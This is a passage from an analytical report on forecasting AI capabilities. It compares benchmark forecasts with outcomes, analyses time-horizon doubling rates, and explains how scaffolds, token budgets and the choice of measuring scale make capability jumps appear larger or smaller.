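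To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted newer ones, using 38 models. When they measured general ability by Ruan's combined score, the typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points. The error was 9.5 points with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and 12.5 when they predicted benchmark scores directly from release dates. They used the Arena ratings for their real forecasts because nearly every frontier model has one.

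Performance on individual tasks is harder to forecast. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that training compute predicts a model's overall score on BIG-Bench but not its score on a particular task.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At about the same time, 421 people filled in a forecasting survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The table compares both sets of forecasts with the outcomes in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert.

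| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

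The outcomes are the best reported scores, so the table gives Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for well-developed scaffolds where they had the data, rather than their lower forecasts for a simple scaffold. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, obtained without much work on the scaffold. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era.

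The survey did well overall, but its worst miss was on hacking. It forecast that scores on Cybench would rise from 35% to 62%, which would have tripled the odds of success. The odds actually rose more than eightfold, or about three doublings instead of 1.6. Some forecasters had reasoned from how hard the problems looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would publish.

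The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking and 65% for autonomy (both from low to medium), and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (from medium to high). OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters on, and a company's ratings depend on its own judgment as well as on measurements. The weapons forecast failed because many respondents doubted that models could give useful help to people without expertise. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study.

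Other forecasts for 2025 were too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

### Time horizons in 2026

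At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought very fast progress was plausible, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August and perhaps 75–80% on Cybench. GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt concluded that the year's progress "didn't involve any very large jumps" and forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

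The description of 2025 has proved more accurate than the forecast. The latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 fell from about 25% at the start of 2025 to 15% that August. Greenblatt raised it to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), after several models in a row had exceeded expectations.

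Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. The longest measured time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and about 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case the recent, faster pace was real. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

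In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to the January forecast and far below Cotra's March forecast of 100 hours. But the March forecast isn't directly comparable with this result, because it referred to tasks like METR's old ones and the November measurement used new, harder tasks.

Judged by pace instead, January's forecast was too slow and March's somewhat too fast. The time horizon would have to double every 5.7 months to grow from Opus 4.5's level to January's 24 hours in the 13 months to the end of 2026, and every three months to reach March's 100 hours. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach about 60 hours.

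Early in 2026, some forecasters expected the rapid growth in time horizons to end soon. Horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and they attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning. They argued that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it used a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power, and horizons would return to doubling about every seven months. They expected this to happen in late 2026 or 2027.

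The predicted slowdown had not happened by November. METR found a speed-up instead when it assessed Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of it to AI doing AI research. Reinforcement learning may have become harder to expand, as the slowdown argument predicted, but contrary to that argument, something else may have replaced it as a source of growth. The argument's forecast for 2027 cannot be checked yet.

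### Why a date is harder to forecast than a score

A defender usually wants to know when models will reach a worrying level. If time horizons double at a constant rate, the calculation is short:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

A threshold eight times the current horizon is three doublings away, which would take 12 months if the doubling time is four months and 21 months if it is seven. The next table adds the effect of error in the threshold estimate, since nobody knows the threshold exactly either.

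| Threshold, as a multiple of the current horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 16 | 16 months | 28 months |

If the doubling time could be anywhere from four to seven months, and the threshold could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the wait could be anywhere from eight months to more than two years.

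An eightfold threshold would be reached in about 19 months at METR's 196-day doubling time since 2019, or about nine months at its 89-day doubling time since 2024. METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days using its older task set, which gives about 11 months.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate. The reasons included METR's new task set and the results of three new models.

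Forecasts also depend on the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with a simple one. For RE-Bench, their central date for matching human experts was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models matched the experts by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date. That is well inside the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years is likely to contain the outcome and is of little use for planning safeguards.

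Broad indices are easier to forecast because skills that improve earlier than expected partly offset those that improve later. In January, Cotra predicted that Epoch AI's general index, which stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, would be at 169 at the end of 2026. Extending the trend in a straight line gives almost exactly the same figure.

Part of the advantage comes from how people ask the question. If the true slope is 20% steeper than the forecaster assumed, the index ends the year three points higher than predicted, which looks like a small miss. The same 20% error in a doubling time shifts a predicted date two years away by about four months.

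Predicting a particular skill from a capability index is harder than predicting the index itself. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that Epoch AI's index had been climbing steadily and fast since September 2024, and that GPT-5 was on trend although the public thought it a flop. Yet a few months later Opus 4.5 surprised most people, including Wiblin, because programmers could suddenly leave it to do whole projects alone. Wiblin thinks the chance of a mistake at any one step had fallen far enough to make handing over a long task worthwhile. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have predicted this change without knowing how low that chance had to be.

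Greenblatt made an error of this sort about software tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt had expected horizons on them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but later raised the estimate to about 20 times. That fivefold difference equals 2.3 doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, a date based on the old estimate would be about nine months too late. Naam's disputed estimate for everyday company work would lead to the opposite error. If horizons for that work are 33 times shorter than on METR's graph, a forecast that ignores the gap would be five doublings too early, or 20 months at the same pace.

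Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the doubling time over the easier range would have predicted later thresholds too early.

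### Missed jumps or underestimated slopes?

In 2026, Greenblatt seems to have underestimated how fast capabilities were improving. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations. Greenblatt could have attributed this to ordinary variation, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations too. The argument that progress would slow was also wrong about the rate of improvement, since growth stayed fast across many releases.

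The clearest example of a jump that a forecast missed is on FrontierMath. Cotra registered predictions for 2025 on 13 December 2024, when the best score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so more than half of the rise came with that one announcement. FrontierMath was the only benchmark in the survey on which Cotra had clearly predicted too little progress.

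The two explanations are hard to separate on Cybench because the survey recorded only a starting score and a final one. The turning point in the second half of 2025, described earlier, suggests that progress sped up during the year.

Forecasts for 2025 were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on hacking, and most of the 2026 forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. None of the forecasters had predicted when a model would complete AISI's cyber ranges, or when self-replication would rise as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Their record therefore can't show whether anyone could have foreseen these two rises, the sharpest in dangerous skills.

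### Whose forecasts get checked

People mostly look back at forecasts that were famous or interestingly wrong. Cotra and Greenblatt both deserve credit for publishing corrections, but this also makes their mistakes easier to find than those of people who never wrote down a number. If enough people make forecasts, some will be right by luck, and those people have the most reason to publicize their forecasts afterward.

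A forecast can also look accurate or much too fast depending on which version of it is graded. AI Futures Project found that time horizons in 2025 had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph it had originally published, which contained an error.

AI Digest avoided some of these problems in its survey by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every one that could be scored. But its respondents were an unusual group. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The same small circle also did much of the forecasting and the grading. Cotra came third in the survey, and AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's review of it. Because the respondents expected fast progress, their low forecast for hacking is more informative than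 the same forecast from sceptics would have been.

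## How test conditions and measuring scales create or hide jumps

Test conditions alone can change a model's score by as much as several months of progress. A forecaster who underestimates next year's scores may therefore have misjudged the models, or may not have known that evaluators would raise the token budget. Even under fixed conditions, the size of a jump depends on the scale an analyst uses, and one critic argues that no existing scale can measure such sizes.

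### The same model under different conditions

The improved scaffold that gained AISI nearly ten percentage points on cyber tasks also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the old scaffold needed. At that success rate, changing the scaffold had the same effect as multiplying the old agent's token budget by almost eight.

If such an upgrade takes a model from 25% to 35%, the odds of success rise by a factor of 1.6, or about 0.7 doublings. With a slope of 1 and the 4.7-month doubling time for hacking, that equals about three months of progress. An evaluator who upgraded the scaffold between two releases and plotted both scores on one graph would wrongly attribute those three months to the new model.

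Scaffolds can also hide improvements in models. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, AISI compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best models in outside developers' best scaffolds. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so a model could improve without raising the highest score overall.

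The gap has since narrowed, as scores with the basic scaffold have risen faster than the overall record. Scaffolds may matter less now, but scores may also be approaching the test's maximum, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the latest models.

Token budgets can have a larger effect. Lyptus Research gave models two million tokens per task, as The Decoder reports, and measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. When it reran the model's failed tasks with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. That increase is almost 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus found for recent models.

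Some of that gain probably came from a second try. Lyptus reran only the failures, so the result could only improve. If attempts were independent and the slope were 1, a second attempt on the original budget would multiply the horizon by 2.4, to about seven and a half hours. But a model that fails a task once usually fails it again. Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, while a method that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%. The second try therefore added less than this calculation suggests, but ten months still overestimates the effect of the larger token budget.

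AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains why newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Older agents stopped making progress early, so a low token cap reduced their scores only a little. AISI and Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

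A fixed token cap can therefore hide more progress with each release. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 5% to 30% takes three doublings of the odds, or 14 months at AISI's pace of one doubling every 4.7 months.

Extra time or spending helps more on some tests than on others. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption schemes, Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 tasks in the first tier with two hours per task, and 47 with 16 hours. The added time mostly let the model finish building and running its attacks, and did little to improve its ability to analyse a scheme. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. An evaluator who raised every budget by the same factor could therefore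 conclude that offensive capabilities had jumped and defensive ones had not.

*Beyond Success Rate* separates the effect of budget from the effect of the model fairly cleanly, by working out what each completed run would have scored if it had stopped at a lower budget. An evaluator who saves the records of long runs can then draw one trend for each budget. The method can't show what a model would have done above its original limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from extra money, but its runs had a low limit.

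### Full tests and missing models

AISI described Mythos Preview's improvement on short hacking tasks as "continued" and its improvement on long simulated attacks as "significant". The short tasks left little room for a higher score, so they could not have shown a large jump even if one had occurred.

A nearly saturated test can also produce a jump. Suppose one model succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts and the next in 99. Three lucky attempts would be enough to make this difference, which quadruples the odds of success. With a slope of 1, the estimated time horizon then doubles twice, equivalent to more than nine months of progress at AISI's pace.

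METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours concerned their size, not the ranking of models. According to The Decoder, METR thought its test set could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. So a test can evidently still rank models when it can no longer measure the gaps between them.

Noise also hides jumps well below the ceiling. METR puts the usual error in a horizon estimate at about a factor of two in each direction, so an estimate could be off by one doubling, or about four months of progress. METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the graph for not separating GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly stronger model released 15 months later. A trend over several years is much easier to see in such data than a jump between neighbouring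 models.

Missing measurements can also make progress look more abrupt than it was. METR doesn't measure every release, and at one point its list of recent models without a time horizon included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If an unmeasured model would have set a record, the next model on the graph appears to make two advances at once. Measuring how many months a model is ahead of the trend corrects for long waits between releases, because the trend keeps rising during the wait, but it doesn't correct for missing models.

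Developers also keep improving a model between its first test and its release. Barry, a researcher who has written analyses for METR and Epoch AI, points out that METR measured the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. METR's graph therefore understates any jump. After testing the later checkpoint too, AISI concluded that a jump in capability doesn't always require a new release.

### Order without distance

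All these problems have practical remedies, such as longer tasks, published budgets and more frequent tests. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of capability. Describing a model as a big leap or a small step requires such a scale, and better testing would not remove this problem.

The argument uses the standard distinction between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale adds a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense, as with length. If one student answers six of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at maths. But we can't conclude from the scores that the first student is 50% better, or that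 the gap between them equals the gap between students who scored two and four.

Recent AI progress looks different on two popular graphs. It is roughly a straight line on Epoch AI's general index, but METR's time horizons curve steeply upward. Lewis argues that both graphs show the same progress with the vertical axis stretched differently. On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each extra six percentage points in its overall score. The table applies that rule to four invented models.

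| Model | Tasks completed | Time horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 hour | |
| B | 46% | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| C | 52% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| D | 58% | 8 hours | 4 hours |

The three steps are equal when measured in tasks completed, but each is twice as large as the one before when measured in hours. This close match between scores and doublings is expected because METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon. Similarly, when Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis.

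Lewis then supposes that each minute of time horizon is a fixed amount of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so the gain of 426 minutes in this one version step would outweigh all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives the same odd result with firmer measurements. A more precise test would not remove this result, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more than its whole previous total.

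This is a strong argument against calling a model "twice as capable" because its horizon doubled, but a weaker one against measuring progress in doublings. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so there were 6.2 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 added another 1.3. Lewis accepts that logarithms bring the numbers closer to most people's impressions, but doubts that this makes each doubling an equal gain in capability.

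The exponential growth in time horizons may also reflect how people work as much as how AI improves. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and that a less able person takes a constant multiple of the time a more able person takes. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks drawn from METR's code. If Lewis is right, a model whose ability rises steadily will have a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

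Epoch AI's index has the same weakness in a less visible form. On its S-shaped curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark is one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances, although the overall picture would stay much the same. The index also has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks. A graph of the ranks alone would therefore look similar, so the straightness of Epoch AI's line is weak evidence that capability has risen steadily.

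### Did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both show faster progress from about 2024. Lewis argues that the two measures may share a flaw, because both join easier tests to harder ones that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it would normally be.

METR's original test set combined 66 very short tasks, 97 longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and seven research problems, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The longer tasks probably show larger differences between models, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps.

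Suppose models' ability rises by the same amount every year, and each year's gain doubles the odds of success on short tasks but quadruples them on long ones. An analyst who counts every doubling of the odds as a doubling of the horizon will find one doubling a year while models are mastering the short tasks, and two a year once the results depend on long tasks. The measured doubling time halves even though ability rises at a constant rate.

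Lewis notes that progress on METR's tasks speeds up when models complete about 25% of them, close to where the very short tasks run out. The index has a similar break. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones and test what reasoning models do best.

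Epoch AI had checked its finding against other data and found that progress sped up on a set of maths benchmarks and on METR's horizons, but not on the machine-learning test WeirdML. Lewis replies that the maths set also joins one older, gently sloping test to several steeper ones. WeirdML is a single test with no join, so Lewis's argument predicts steady progress there. That is a fair point, but one gently sloping test could also miss a real change.

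*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper, provides a more direct check. Horizons measured without the very short tasks grew between 2023 and 2025 at a rate within 11% of the overall rate since 2019. If the join had a large effect, the longer tasks alone should have shown much faster growth. The result therefore suggests that the join had little effect on the trend up to early 2025, but the paper predates most of the period of fast growth.

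The pace since then can't show whether the acceleration is real, because the join between tests in Lewis's account would also make the line permanently steeper. Fithian's re-analysis helps little because, although it let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, it assumed that a gain in ability changes the odds of success equally on every task, which Lewis disputes. An analyst could test Lewis's argument by letting short and long tasks differ in sharpness and then comparing the pace before and after 2024.

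Other evidence suggests that at least some of the acceleration is real. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, as the essay *METR Time Horizons* argues. METR also found a speed-up in Anthropic's unreleased models more than a year after the supposed 2024 join, though newer and sharper benchmarks could have created another join. In hacking, AISI and Lyptus both found faster growth on their own tasks, but their task collections also range from easy to hard.

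The 2024 acceleration is probably partly real, but METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index are not independent evidence for it, and neither graph reliably shows its size. The case for an acceleration since late 2025 is stronger.

### Units that mean something outside the test

METR describes its trend as exponential because an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. It also rejected a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. These results show how horizons grew in hours, but not that an hour is a fixed amount of capability, so they are compatible with most of Lewis's argument.

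A better defence of measuring in hours is that employers already pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over tasks twice as long may be worth roughly twice as much, regardless of how its intelligence has changed. Lewis considers this reasonable but finds that time horizons are only loosely linked to actual output. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, and the later figure comes with many caveats.

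Models' time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR found similar horizons in maths and software, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight. Naam's disputed comparison with companies' internal work found a gap almost as large.

Lewis thinks money is probably the least bad unit. Irregular has proposed measuring hacking ability by the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a small token budget few attempts succeed, so the figure is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. In AISI's tests with up to 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, a model that succeeded once in ten attempts would cost about $100 per success.

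Cost per success in dollars has a true zero, and a defender can compare it with the price of hiring an expert. If it halves, attackers can afford twice as many successes on the same budget, which is a meaningful change whether or not the model has become twice as capable. But the figure would also fall if the developer cut its prices. And a task that nobody has solved has no finite cost, so the first success would again look like an infinite jump.

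### Months ahead on different scales

A lead given in months still depends on the measuring scale, even though a month is always the same length. To calculate the lead, an analyst has to extend the trend beyond the data, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

Suppose the best time horizon was one hour in month 0, two hours in month 4 and four hours in month 8, and a new model appears in month 12. For each of three scales, the table shows how far ahead the new model would be of a straight line through the records of months 4 and 8. The success rates assume a slope of 1.

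| Scale for the trend | New model has an 8-hour horizon | New model has a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4 months ahead | 20 months ahead |
| Doublings of the horizon | On trend | 4 months ahead |
| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead |

The eight-hour model is exactly on trend when progress is measured in doublings, but is a small jump when it is measured in hours. The 16-hour model is ahead of trend on every scale, by four to 20 months depending on the scale. Similarly, AI Impacts' count of jumps in warship size depended on the growth curve it assumed.

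Past results can still give the analyst a reason to choose one scale over the other. Here, the record from month 0 lies on the line only if the analyst uses doublings. On the hours scale, the line implies a horizon of zero in month 0, when the true figure was one hour. An analyst can measure a lead without knowing the true scale of capability, by finding a scale on which past progress was regular and assuming that it would have stayed regular.

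However, the data often can't identify one best curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives dates for two of the four curves that fitted METR's January data equally well. A horizon of 125 years would arrive between June 2031 and October 2033 if the doubling time stays constant, or between July 2028 and March 2032 if it gradually shortens. A model well ahead of the constant-doubling curve could be close to the other one.

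The apparent size of a jump also depends on which earlier models are used for comparison. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The line that Cotra extended in January reaches about 167 by early November, which would put Fable 5.2 roughly five months ahead. Including strong recent models in the fit would steepen the line and reduce that lead.

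The comparison is only approximate, because Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index. The new method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models. It helps show whether one model is really ahead of another, but not whether ten points at 130 represent the same gain as ten points at 170.

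A claim that a model is some number of months ahead of trend is definite enough for others to check only if it specifies the trend, the scale and the earlier models used for comparison. Epoch AI's seven-month lead for Mythos Preview is measured against a straight-line trend on Epoch's cyber index, and the error range doesn't account for the possibility that another scale would have been better.

Other claims don't depend on the scale. Stretching an axis doesn't change which of two models scored higher on a given test, or which model first completed a task. For example, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" and earlier models did not. But both kinds of claim still depend on the token budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts. The order of models can also change with the mix of tasks, since newer hacking models did worse than their predecessors on some of AISI's tasks.

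Claims about the size of changes are much weaker. Whether one jump was larger than another elsewhere on the scale depends on how the scale is spaced, and so does whether progress has accelerated. The right choice of scale can turn any record of continuous improvement into a straight line. A reported acceleration is more convincing if it also appears on a scale, such as cost, that was chosen beforehand for other reasons.

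Defenders can measure how long a model's lead lasted, without extrapolating, by waiting for other models to catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, a finding that required only a performance ranking and release dates. The same comparison will eventually show how long rivals took to match Mythos Preview, and therefore how long access to that level of skill stayed restricted. It won't show when the old trend would have reached that level, because rivals may have sped up too.
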